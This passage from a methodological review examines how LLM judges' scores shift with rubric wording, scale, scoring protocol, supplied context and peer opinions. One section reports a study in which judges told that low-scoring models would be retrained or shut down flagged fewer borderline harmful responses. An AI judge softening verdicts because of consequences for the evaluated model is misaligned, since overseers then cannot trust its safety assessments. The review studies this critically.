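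For the first test, a language model rewrote the policy by restructuring its sentences, replacing words with synonyms or moving the exceptions to a separate section at the front. Three people compared the old and new versions on six aspects of meaning, such as what the policy covers and how strongly it forbids something. Weng and colleagues kept only the versions that all three accepted as equivalent. For the second test, they compared a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks but, for example, counted only clear and significant violations instead of any violation.

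| Judge | Verdicts that changed on an identical rerun | Additional changes after rewording | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

In Weng and colleagues' experiment, the lenient policy changed at least 32 per cent of each judge's verdicts, and 515 of the 516 changes were from unsafe to safe, as expected. Rewording had a much smaller effect, though not a negligible one for the cheaper models. Moving the exceptions changed an additional 9.1 per cent of DeepSeek's verdicts, and restructuring sentences changed 10.4 per cent of Gemini's. These figures point to a milder conclusion than the one Weng and colleagues draw, which is that the judges react about equally strongly to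 real and cosmetic changes and cannot tell them apart.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the five judges, changed no more verdicts when the policy was reworded than on a rerun with the same wording. Weng and colleagues call 31 per cent of its changed verdicts unreasonable because they occurred on clear cases after an equivalent rewording, but run-to-run variation explains these changes better than the wording does.

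A judge can change its verdicts in the right direction but change too many or too few. DeepSeek changed more than twice as many verdicts as Claude Haiku after the same policy change, so they cannot both have applied the lenient standard as intended. One of the benchmarks has human labels under both a strict and a lenient standard, which Weng and colleagues used to separate clear cases from ambiguous ones. Comparing the judges' changes with those labels would show which judge changed about the right number of verdicts.

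Some weaker judges usually keep their verdict even when a criterion is reversed. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the criteria for answers to medical questions and left the answers unchanged. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, should have reversed its verdict every time, but did so for only 16.8 per cent of one model's answers and 32.2 per cent of another's. The study had no human raters, and another language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may not have been exact opposites of the originals. The judge is also small and old, so the exact figures are probably weak evidence about current models.

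Newer judges can still misapply negative criteria. In preliminary checks for *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) used a medical criterion that a reply meets only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a reply that consisted entirely of follow-up questions. Haiku correctly wrote that the reply failed, but marked the criterion as met in its final output. It had understood the reply but mixed up what "true" meant. A developer could avoid this error by asking the judge whether the reply contains a question, then converting the answer to a pass or fail.

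### The length of the scale

Li and colleagues tested how the scale affects scoring by both people and models, so they could tell whose scoring changed. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. Both groups could give fractional scores on every scale. The students used the scales in random order.

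The items came from six benchmarks, 25 from each. Two benchmarks, SummEval (machine-written news summaries) and MT-Bench (chatbot conversations), test how well evaluators judge the quality of AI work. The other four cover different judgements, such as how similar two sentences are. The table gives the ICC for absolute agreement between the students' average and the models' average.

| Material | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
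|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral dilemmas (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the scale from 0 to 5 gives the best agreement overall, but its advantage over 0 to 100 is very small. The students' and the models' average scores differed by an average of 11.1 per cent of the scale's length on 0 to 5, 11.5 per cent on 0 to 100 and 12.2 per cent on 0 to 10. When Li and colleagues ran two of the models at four temperatures, 0 to 5 gave better agreement than 0 to 10 in all eight comparisons, but better agreement than 0 to 100 in only five.

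The eight comparisons used the same human scores, so anything unusual about how the students used the 0–10 scale would affect them all. The students agreed with each other least on that scale (0.941, against 0.957 and 0.953 on the other two), mainly because agreement among the six men fell to 0.836. The models, however, agreed with each other slightly better on it than on the other two. The lower agreement between students and models may therefore come from the students, which an experiment that changed the scale only for the models could not have shown.

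Results from any single benchmark are too uncertain to guide the choice of scale. An ordinary correlation of 0.5 from 25 items has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.75. Comparisons between scales are somewhat more precise because they use the same items, but the 0-to-10 scale's better result on chatbot answers could easily be due to chance.

The models also agreed less well about the quality of AI work than the overall figures suggest. On the scale from 0 to 5, the reliability of the models' average was 0.573 for summaries and 0.632 for chatbot answers, compared with 0.930 and 0.899 for the students. Pooling the six benchmarks raises the ICC because the items then differ much more from one another.

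Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, seem to contradict Li and colleagues. They had ten newer models rate the sentiment or toxicity of about 1,000 sentences written by Grok 4.1, then converted every score to the 1-to-7 scale the human raters had used. On a typical sentence, the converted scores differed from the human average by 0.44 points when the models had used scales of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, and by 0.55 points when they had used scales of 1 to 7 or −3 to 3.

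Rounding probably explains much of the difference. On the two coarser scales, the examples in the prompts showed only whole numbers, while the human average could fall anywhere between them. A judge whose estimate matched the human average exactly would still miss by about 0.25 points on average after rounding to a whole number. Li and colleagues removed this disadvantage by allowing fractions. The two studies suggest that letting a judge score in finer steps helps, and that the highest number on the scale matters much less.

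The numbers used in a scale can also affect scores. On the scale from −3 to 3, the judges overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, perhaps because they treated 0 as "neutral" when it was the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. Longer prompts that explained the scores reduced the error. For some judges, changing the scale alone moved the average score by as much as 0.93 points. The human raters used only one scale, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have made the same mistake.

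### Scoring criteria together or separately

A judge can score criteria one at a time, score them all in one response, or give only an overall score. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared these procedures for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. One of its datasets, InfoBench, contains five language models' responses to each of 50 instructions. Three experts had given each response an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about whether it followed each part of the instruction. The composite score was the share of questions answered yes.

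The table gives Kendall's tau between each judge and the experts, comparing overall scores with overall scores and composites with composites.

| Procedure for the judge | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Overall score, with three examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |
| Yes-or-no questions, one per call | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Yes-or-no questions, one per call, with three examples | 0.471 | 0.426 |
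| Yes-or-no questions, all in one call | 0.167 | 0.166 |

Putting all the questions in one call removed most of the agreement. Both models then leaned heavily towards answering yes, so good and bad responses received similar scores. Huynh and colleagues think a model's early impression of the response influences its later answers. In the Japanese counselling study, asking the models for all five scores in one call could therefore have changed their scores considerably.

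The effect depends on the task. Huynh and colleagues also used student essays, which serve only as a comparison because people wrote them. Scoring the essay criteria together instead of separately never changed tau by more than 0.06, and sometimes improved it slightly. Each essay criterion allowed several marks, so an evaluator that was generous overall could still rank the essays.

Overall scoring does better than separate yes-or-no questions in the table, but the comparison is not quite fair because the two rows use different human scores as the standard. Even the experts' own overall scores agreed with their composites at a tau of only about 0.53. One likely reason is that the composite gives every part of an instruction the same weight. For example, if a user asks for a vegetarian recipe in under 100 words, a 90-word beef recipe is useless but still meets half the requirements.

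Examples didn't help consistently either. For the essays, Huynh and colleagues combined three examples with extra context and separate calls. GPT-4o's agreement with the human scorers on word choice in one set of essays rose from 0.452 with separate calls alone to 0.554, while Llama's fell from 0.547 to 0.507. On InfoBench, examples raised both models' agreement on the overall score, but neither increase was statistically significant.

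None of the human scorers used the edited rubrics, which means GPT-4o's scores agreed more closely with theirs when its instructions differed more from theirs. This may be because trained scorers already know what a model has to learn from examples. Giving human and model scorers the same text makes a comparison cleaner, but it does not guarantee that they understand it in the same way.

An overall score can also depend on things that are not in the rubric. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four older judges compare answers to Arena-Hard prompts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict in the same response. They tested how well the five criterion scores $f_1$ to $f_5$ could predict the overall verdict $o$:

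$$o = \beta_0 + \beta_1 f_1 + \beta_2 f_2 + \beta_3 f_3 + \beta_4 f_4 + \beta_5 f_5 + \varepsilon$$

The $\beta$ values are the weights that best fit the judge's verdicts, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the verdicts that the criteria don't explain. A judge that always combined the criteria with the same weights would have an $\varepsilon$ near zero. Feuer and colleagues also tried a more flexible formula that lets the criteria interact. The unexplained share of the variation was still 26.2 per cent for GPT-4o mini, 44.6 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and, for DeepSeek-R1-32B, about 90 per cent without reasoning and 70.8 per cent with it.

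Some of the unexplained variation may be random, so these percentages don't directly measure hidden criteria. Feuer and colleagues also had no human evaluators do the same task, so it is unclear how much unexplained variation is normal. But the results show that a judge's overall verdict can differ greatly from any weighted composite of its own scores.

The judges also barely distinguished between the criteria. For most pairs of criteria the rank correlation was above 0.93, so a composite of all five added little information to any one of them. When Feuer and colleagues had the judges score one criterion at a time, the raw scores changed a lot but the ranking of the AI systems stayed the same.

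### Counting rubric items instead of scoring directly

The largest shifts in average scores come from Baek, Hur and Kim (2026), in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*. Four open models wrote treatment advice for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes, and each model then scored all the advice on seven questions, such as whether it warned of side effects. They scored everything under two protocols. In direct scoring, the judge gave a number from 0 to 100 with only general descriptions of what high and low scores meant. In rubric scoring, it received a list of points that advice for that particular patient should cover and marked each one 0 (absent or wrong), 1 (partly covered) or 2 (fully covered). The final score was

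$$100 \times \frac{\sum_e s_e}{2E}$$

where $s_e$ is the mark for point $e$ and $E$ is the number of points. Advice that fully covers three of five points and omits the other two gets 100 × 6/10 = 60, however sensible it sounds as a whole.

| Judge | Average, direct scoring | Average, rubric scoring | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 84.4 | 38.7 | −45.7 |
| Qwen-3.5 | 71.5 | 40.7 | −30.8 |
| GLM-5 | 76.0 | 51.2 | −24.8 |
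| Nemotron | 73.0 | 50.7 | −22.3 |

Gemma-4 went from the most lenient judge to the strictest, so correcting for its leniency under one protocol would make its scores worse under the other. The more detailed rubric also barely narrowed the range of the judges' averages, which was 12.9 points in direct scoring and 12.5 in rubric scoring.

The scoring protocol affected which AI system looked better. When the same judges scored the same advice, Gemma-4's advice scored higher than Qwen-3.5's in direct scoring but lower on all seven questions in rubric scoring.

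Baek and colleagues favour the rubric because it separated good advice from bad more clearly. Each model had written half of its advice using reference documents, which should have made it better. Scores for advice written with and without the documents differed by 10 to 17 points in direct scoring, depending on the question, and by 20 to 72 points in rubric scoring.

This is a real advantage if the rubric lists the right points, and three senior diabetes specialists had checked it. But the documents contained the points that the rubric rewarded, so the design itself accounted for part of the wider gap. On one question, about South Korea's insurance coverage rules, the average score for advice written without the documents fell from 68 to 7. No clinician scored the advice, so it is unclear which protocol came closer to expert judgement.

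The experiment changed both the information in the rubric and the method of calculating the score, and Baek and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of these changes. Giving a judge the patient's list but asking for a direct score from 0 to 100 would show how much of the drop comes from the list.

Telling the judges to be strict instead of lenient did not have the same effect as giving them the rubric. It lowered their averages by only 1.3 to 3.5 points in direct scoring, and by 4.2 to 8.2 points when they had the rubric. Asking them to reason step by step made little difference under either protocol. The rubric made Nemotron's scores less repeatable, raising their standard deviation across runs from 5.7 to 12.6 points.

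More detailed instructions also reduced leniency in a second experiment by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, which had no human raters. Ten judges received answers to 600 difficult exam questions, together with the official answers, and marked each as correct or incorrect. Leniency here means the share of a judge's mistakes that favour the answer, and the most detailed prompt lowered it by 28.9 percentage points. The judges were right 96.5 per cent of the time, so a typical judge made about 21 mistakes, and the prompt mainly changed whether those mistakes favoured the answer. The 96.5 per cent figure is partly circular, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated a verdict as correct when at least 90 per cent of the judge set-ups agreed on it.

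### Clearer rubrics and the wrong kind of agreement

Han and Kim tested whether clarifying the disputed parts of a rubric reduces disagreement among LLM judges when no human scores guide the rewriting. Five judges from three companies, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, first scored a practice set clause by clause. Opus 5.5 then rewrote the clauses that had caused the most disagreement, using the disputed cases and the judges' reasons. Where possible, it added examples on which all the judges had agreed. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other clauses in the same way.

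The judges then scored new material from three datasets that already had human ratings. The table shows how agreement changed compared with the original rubric, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. Han and Kim measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha. They used a different measure of agreement with people for each dataset, so the values in the last column cannot be compared between rows.

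| Material | Change in agreement among judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries (SummEval) | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Chat replies (USR) | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On the news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha from 0.577 to 0.646, as intended, while the control edits left it at 0.572. But agreement with the human experts did not improve. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance. The drop for medical conversations was not significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

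Han and Kim suggest that the rewriting may have led the judges to share a reading that the human raters did not have. Suppose, for example, that evaluators using the lease rubric mark ten replies as pass or fail on whether they contain a "clear warning". Eight replies contain some warning, but the experts pass only the five that name what the tenant could lose. Two of the four LLM judges read the clause as the experts do, and the other two accept any warning.

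Judges who read the clause the same way agree on all ten replies, and judges who read it differently agree on seven. Of the six pairs of judges, two share a reading and four do not, so average agreement is (2 × 100 + 4 × 70)/6 = 80 per cent. Rewriting the clause can raise average agreement to 100 per cent in two ways.

| Clause | Agreement among judges | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "clear warning" | 80% | 85% |
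| Rewritten: any warning is enough | 100% | 70% |
| Rewritten: the warning must name the loss | 100% | 100% |

Anyone who saw only the judges' scores would think that both rewrites had worked equally well.

The evidence that this happened on the news summaries is suggestive at best. On all three datasets, the rewrites of disputed clauses led to lower agreement with people than the control rewrites did, although every confidence interval included zero. But Han and Kim compared the experts with the average of the five judges, and averaging already cancels much of the random disagreement between judges. If the rewriting had removed only random disagreement, a rough calculation suggests that the average's agreement with the experts would have risen from 0.501 to about 0.51, a gain too small for the experiment to detect. The results do make a large improvement unlikely, and a developer who saw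 alpha rise by 0.069 might well have expected one.

The experts had also scored the summaries with the original instructions. If new experts used the rewritten rubric, they might adopt the judges' reading, and agreement between people and models would rise. That would be an improvement only if the new reading was what the rubric's author wanted. A human panel can therefore detect a misleading rewrite only if it scores by the intended standard, not just by the rewritten text.

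Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, found a similar rise in agreement when language models rated political parties in the Middle East and North Africa. The study serves only as a comparison because the models weren't scoring AI systems. They first placed parties on scales from −10 to 10 with only the two ends named, and later did so again with written definitions. Across eight models, the average gap between two models' scores fell from 2.43 to 2.12 points. Scoring without definitions first takes little extra work and shows how much difference the definitions make.

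Gara argues that an arbitrary definition would have moved the scores without bringing the models closer together. That is true of a vague definition, but a precise one could bring them together around almost any standard. For example, one model's score for the Israeli party Likud on commitment to liberal democracy fell from 4 to −3 once the definition included how a party uses power as well as whether it supports elections. Gara regards this as a correction, and it brought the model closer to the others, but it came from a decision about what the scale should measure. Gara acknowledges that the experiment has no independent human ratings, so it cannot show whether the models moved closer to the truth or only to the definition.

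Some disagreements shouldn't be removed by rewriting the rubric. Five models placed Hayat Tahrir al-Sham near −10 on a scale of whether a party supports or opposes the regime, and four placed it near 8. The group had overthrown the Syrian government and formed its own, and some models scored its stance toward the old regime while others scored its stance toward the new one. Defining "the regime" as one of the two would produce agreement but hide a real ambiguity in the question.

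For ordinary ambiguities, Han and Kim recommend using the judges' disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a few human scores or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. This can take little human work. In the lease example, only three replies contain a warning without naming the loss, so an expert would need to score only those three to determine which rewrite to use.

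## Experiments that change what evaluators are told

Two evaluators can apply the same rubric identically and still disagree because one knows something the other doesn't. An evaluator who has the tenant's lease can see that the lease assistant gave the wrong notice period, while one without it sees only a confident, well-organised reply. To measure such effects, researchers keep the outputs fixed and change the information evaluators receive.

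### When a score ought to move

Evaluators need some context to apply the rubric, such as a summary's source document, the policy a system had to follow, or the answer to a question with only one correct answer. If a score changes when an evaluator receives this information, the change should be a correction. Other context should not affect the score, including the reputation of the system's maker, other people's answers, and what will happen to the system if it scores badly. A score that changes for these reasons is biased. The size of a change doesn't show whether it is a correction or a bias, so an experiment also needs a standard of quality, such as labels from people who had the relevant documents.

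Deciding whether to tell evaluators the system's stated purpose is hard. Evaluators need to know "This assistant is for tenants with no legal training" to score clarity, because a paragraph that is clear to a lawyer may be useless to a tenant, but that statement has no bearing on correctness. "We built this assistant to be exceptionally careful" is a claim about quality that evaluators are supposed to check. A useful test is whether the rubric's author would want the score on a criterion to change if the statement were different.

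The same document often contains both information that evaluators need and information that should not affect their scores. For example, an evaluator who scores an AI agent for signs of consciousness needs to know whether it has a component that monitors the agent's thinking, since the output may not reveal this. A project description that mentions such a component will probably also mention the developer's hope that the agent will become self-aware, which should not count.

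Consequences can also be relevant in principle. A system that advises emergency doctors may need a stricter standard than one that suggests recipes. If so, the rubric should state that standard, because evaluators who are told only that the system is used in an emergency room will each decide for themselves how much stricter to be.

### From two criteria to the composite

Suppose an LLM judge scores one of the lease assistant's replies under four conditions, with or without the lease and with or without being told that a famous law firm built the assistant. The lease shows that the reply is wrong about the notice period, so seeing it should lower the correctness score from 4 to 1. Being told about the law firm raises the clarity and caution scores by one point each. The last two columns give the composite score with equal weights and with the developer's weights (correctness 40 per cent,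 caution 30, completeness 20, clarity 10). All the numbers are invented.

| What the judge is told | Correctness | Completeness | Clarity | Caution | Equal weights | Developer's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.75 | 3.7 |
| The lease | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.00 | 2.5 |
| The law firm's name | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.25 | 4.1 |
| Both | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3.50 | 2.9 |

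With equal weights, the lease lowers the composite by 3/4 = 0.75 and the firm's name raises it by 2/4 = 0.5. If a judge receives both, its composite falls by only 0.25, so it seems to hardly react to context. If the pass mark is 3.5, the firm's name also turns a justified fail into a pass. The developer's weights favour correctness, so they make the correction from the lease larger and the bias from the name smaller, but the two effects are visible only in the separate criterion marks.

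### Judges with and without the source

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) most directly tests the effect of withholding information that judges need. It gave identical judges the same outputs with or without the material those outputs had to be consistent with. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not allow an estimate. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

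Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 then judged 1,100 claims that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of bad items flagged} + \text{share of good items left alone}}{2}$$

Random guessing scores 0.5. The three judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Without the document, Opus 4.8 did hardly any better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it costs at least ten times as much per token.

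The labels record whether the document supports the claim, so neither a person nor a model can reliably reproduce them without reading the document. A developer who left it out of the judge's prompt would measure poor agreement with people and might wrongly blame the model or pay for a more expensive one.

A missing policy causes similar problems. In a smaller test, Kumar and colleagues showed a judge 300 replies and the user's request, but hid the requirements on length, format and wording. A model then revised its replies to address the judge's complaints. The revisions fixed 28 unmet requirements but broke 66 that the replies had already met. When the researchers told the model to revise without giving it any complaints, its replies improved.

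The judge also needs the right source. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge the source for a different question, it made an average of 20.9 complaints about each error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the correct one. (These counts pool three runs, which is partly why they are so high.) Mixing the correct source with up to ten irrelevant documents did much less damage, lowering the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. The judge also didn't need most of the source. Given only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11 per cent of the text, it found 98 per cent as many errors as with the full source, though it made slightly more false complaints.

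Giving evaluators information they need does not always help. On long documents, giving the judge the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, perhaps because the judge couldn't find the relevant passage. On translations from English, providing the original text lowered the share of errors found by 7 to 11 percentage points.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, found that extra information helps mainly when a judge lacks it. Their 13 judges decided whether users' requests were safe and did not score AI output, so the study is only a point of comparison here. Explanations of slang and events from after July 2024 raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unsafe requests a judge flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Explanations of regional terms brought no consistent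 benefit, probably because most of the judges already knew the terms. Giving judges explanations meant for other requests did no notable harm.

The judges were much less likely to apply a new definition of safety. Alloula and colleagues report that the judges mostly kept to their usual standard of what is unsafe when the written policy departed from it. The more lenient policy in the experiment by Weng and colleagues did change at least 32 per cent of each judge's verdicts, but it only moved the threshold for risks that the judges already recognised. A policy that makes an ordinary question about wine unsafe requires them to flag something they wouldn't otherwise treat as a risk. A developer with unusual rules therefore can't assume that a judge applies them just because they are in its prompt, and should test it on cases where the rules differ from common sense.

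### Reference answers

Many developers already have a correct answer to the task, so they give it to the judge as a reference. Whether this helps depends on how many correct answers the task has. Kumar and colleagues tested this on news summaries, where a judge had to find the sentences with factual errors. The references were summaries written by people.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
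|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Source article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Giving the judge the article helped mainly by stopping it from flagging correct sentences as errors, and adding the reference summary undid most of that benefit. A good summary leaves things out, so a true sentence may have no counterpart in the reference. The judge apparently treated such sentences as unsupported even when the article supported them.

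The reference answer had the opposite effect on questions with a single correct answer. Balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither aid, 0.852 with the background facts and 0.919 with the reference answer. Part of the reference answer's advantage is trivial, because a correct reply often repeats it and the judge only has to notice the match.

The same caution applies to a check in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026). Four judges scored answers taken from the benchmarks, not from an AI system, on a scale from 1 to 5. Without the official answer, they gave correct answers an average of 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32. When they saw it, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, so the gap grew from 1.59 to 3.30 points. This was an easy test, because the correct answers were identical to the official ones. The more worrying result is how poorly the judges separated correct answers from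 wrong ones without seeing the official answer.

Giving a judge the user's question can lead it to flag more correct answers. Without the background facts, the judge in Kumar and colleagues' experiment flagged 20 per cent of correct answers when it was given only the answer, and 54 per cent when it was also given the question. They suspect that the judge formed its own answer to the question and then marked down anything different. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not explain the whole difference.

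### Blinding

Blinding means withholding information that could bias an evaluator. In clinical trials, the doctors who assess patients often don't know who received the treatment. The term can be confusing in research on LLM judges. Kumar and colleagues call a judge "blind" when it lacks the source, which makes judging harder. Guerra and colleagues use the word for a judge that can't see other agents' opinions, a restriction that may protect it from bias.

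A well-designed blind therefore hides only information that should not affect the score. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had to decide what to hide in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, which tested whether AI models can recognise intentions. Nine models described short silent animations of triangles. In some animations, one triangle coaxed or mocked another. Three LLM judges then scored each description from 0 to 5 for how much intention it attributed to the triangles, and from 0 to 3 for how well it fitted what the animation was meant to show.

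The judges knew the type of animation and what happened in it, as the human raters in the original psychology studies had, but not which model had written the description. An evaluator needs to know what happened to decide whether "coaxing" is right. But the first version of the prompt also gave the score that a typical adult's description receives, which the human raters never had. Zhang and colleagues wanted to compare the models with those adults, so the prompt in effect gave the judges the expected result.

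Zhang and colleagues had the same judges score the same descriptions again after removing the expected score, 4 or 5, from the prompt. For the animations about intentions, the models' mean fell from 2.46 to 2.31 when the frames carried numbers and from 2.33 to 2.25 when they did not. Including the expected score therefore raised the means slightly, but they were far below the typical adult average of 4.3 with or without it. Zhang and colleagues never removed the script, so the experiment measures the effect of the anchor but not the value of the information the judges needed. No people scored these descriptions, so it is unknown how closely the scores from either prompt match human judgement.

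### Other agents' answers

Developers often have several AI agents discuss a question before one of them answers. Guerra and colleagues tested whether a judge of the final answer should see the discussion too. An agent answered a question alone, then again after reading the views of six fictional, named people. The six all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split evenly. Six LLM judges scored the agent's second answer for accuracy, once without seeing the discussion and once after seeing it.

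Scoring the same answer twice is essential because the discussion also changes the answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the estimated probability that an answer endorsed the wrong claim was 14.2 per cent with no discussion and 32.6 per cent when all six people in it were wrong. If each answer were scored only once, lower scores from a judge who saw the discussion could mean either that the answers were worse or that the judge had reacted to the discussion.

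Guerra and colleagues separated the two with a statistical model of each judge's scores:

$$\mu_{ij} = \alpha_j(\theta_i - \beta_j) + \gamma_j d_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of answer $i$, $\beta_j$ is how strict judge $j$ is, and $\alpha_j$ is how sharply it distinguishes good answers from bad. The last term applies only when the judge sees the discussion. In that term, $d_i$ is 1 if the six people were right, 0 if they were split, and −1 if they were wrong. A judge that ignores the discussion has a $\gamma_j$ of zero.

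On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B came very close to that, at −0.008. Mistral-7B was at +0.637, so its odds of giving a higher mark rose by a factor of about 1.9 when the six people were right and fell by the same factor when they were wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini moved in the opposite direction. An average over such a panel could look stable because the judges' reactions partly cancel. The four smaller judges also disagreed widely before they saw any discussion, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.235 across three benchmarks.

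Some of this may be correction rather than bias. When the six people are right, their discussion contains the correct answer, and a judge can use it to mark down a wrong one. The formula can't distinguish correction from bias because it leaves out whether the agent's answer agreed with the six people. Splitting the scores by that agreement would show whether a judge simply agrees with the group or uses the discussion as a source of facts. Without that split, the study is good evidence that judges react differently to a discussion, but weaker evidence about how much harm those reactions do.

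Guerra and colleagues suggest that a judge first score the answer without seeing the discussion, then read the discussion and report any change to the score. This keeps the first score free of outside opinions, and the judge still sees evidence that might help.

### Consequences of the verdict

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether LLM judges become more lenient when told how their scores will affect the model they are judging. Three judges labelled 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. The prompt either mentioned no consequences or stated one of three: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

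The effect was clearest on borderline responses, which another model had written to be subtly harmful. The table shows the percentage of these responses, for each of two safety benchmarks, that each judge called unsafe.

| Benchmark and judge | No consequences | Retraining | Shutdown | Wide release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| HarmBench, DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
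| HarmBench, DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |
| WildGuard, Qwen2.5-72B | 41.3 | 41.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| WildGuard, DeepSeek-R1 32B | 34.9 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 37.2 |
| WildGuard, DeepSeek-V3 | 43.3 | 40.7 | 40.0 | 39.3 |

On HarmBench, judges told of consequences flagged 7 to 30 per cent fewer borderline responses than judges that were not. Gupta and colleagues give this as the range for all comparisons with a non-zero baseline, but it holds only for the nine HarmBench comparisons. On WildGuard, the results ranged from 19 per cent fewer to 7 per cent more.

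The results for the other types of response are similarly mixed. Across all four types, the percentage of unsafe verdicts on HarmBench fell in 30 comparisons and rose in 3. On WildGuard it fell in 15, rose in 13 and stayed the same in 8. On a third benchmark, of ordinary questions, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 became stricter towards refusals. DeepSeek-V3 called 55.0 per cent of refusals unsafe when it was told of no consequences and 66.3 per cent when it was told that the model might be shut down. The judges were therefore not generally more lenient, contrary to what Gupta and colleagues conclude.

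Even the HarmBench result is hard to interpret, because each judge scored each response only once per condition. All three warnings share one baseline, so a judge that was unusually strict in that run would look more lenient under every warning. Yorke's method of running the same instructions twice would have measured this variation between runs. Gupta and colleagues also expected the prospect of wide release to make judges stricter, but on HarmBench it mostly made them more lenient, much like the threats. The judges may have reacted to having any extra text in the prompt rather than to the fate of the model, and the experiment had no control with an extra paragraph about something harmless to test this.

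The judges also had no rubric. Their prompt asked for a safe or unsafe verdict without defining either word. They labeled more than half of the refusals to ordinary questions unsafe, which suggests they sometimes took "unsafe" to mean "unhelpful". A judge with a clear definition would have been harder to sway.

Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences, and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning will not expose this bias. But the search terms included "consequence" and "production", which should turn up by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful text, so a count of zero may mean that the search did not work.

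### What people expect of a model

People can be influenced too. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six GPT or Claude models on three tasks: recreating an image, writing a job application message and inventing funny acronyms. Beforehand, each person saw a page that either described the model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker model from the same family. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5.

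Before typing anything, people rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 if the page oversold it, 5.33 if the page was accurate and 4.79 if the page undersold it. For usefulness and ease of use, the averages were 4.21, 4.05 and 3.96 out of 5, in the same order. After the three tasks, the gap between the oversold and undersold groups was smaller but remained.

The quality of the finished work depended on which model people had actually used, not on the description on the page. GPT-5 scored the work with a rubric, and human raters who knew neither the model nor the description scored a sample. Their scores correlated about as well with GPT-5's as with one another's.

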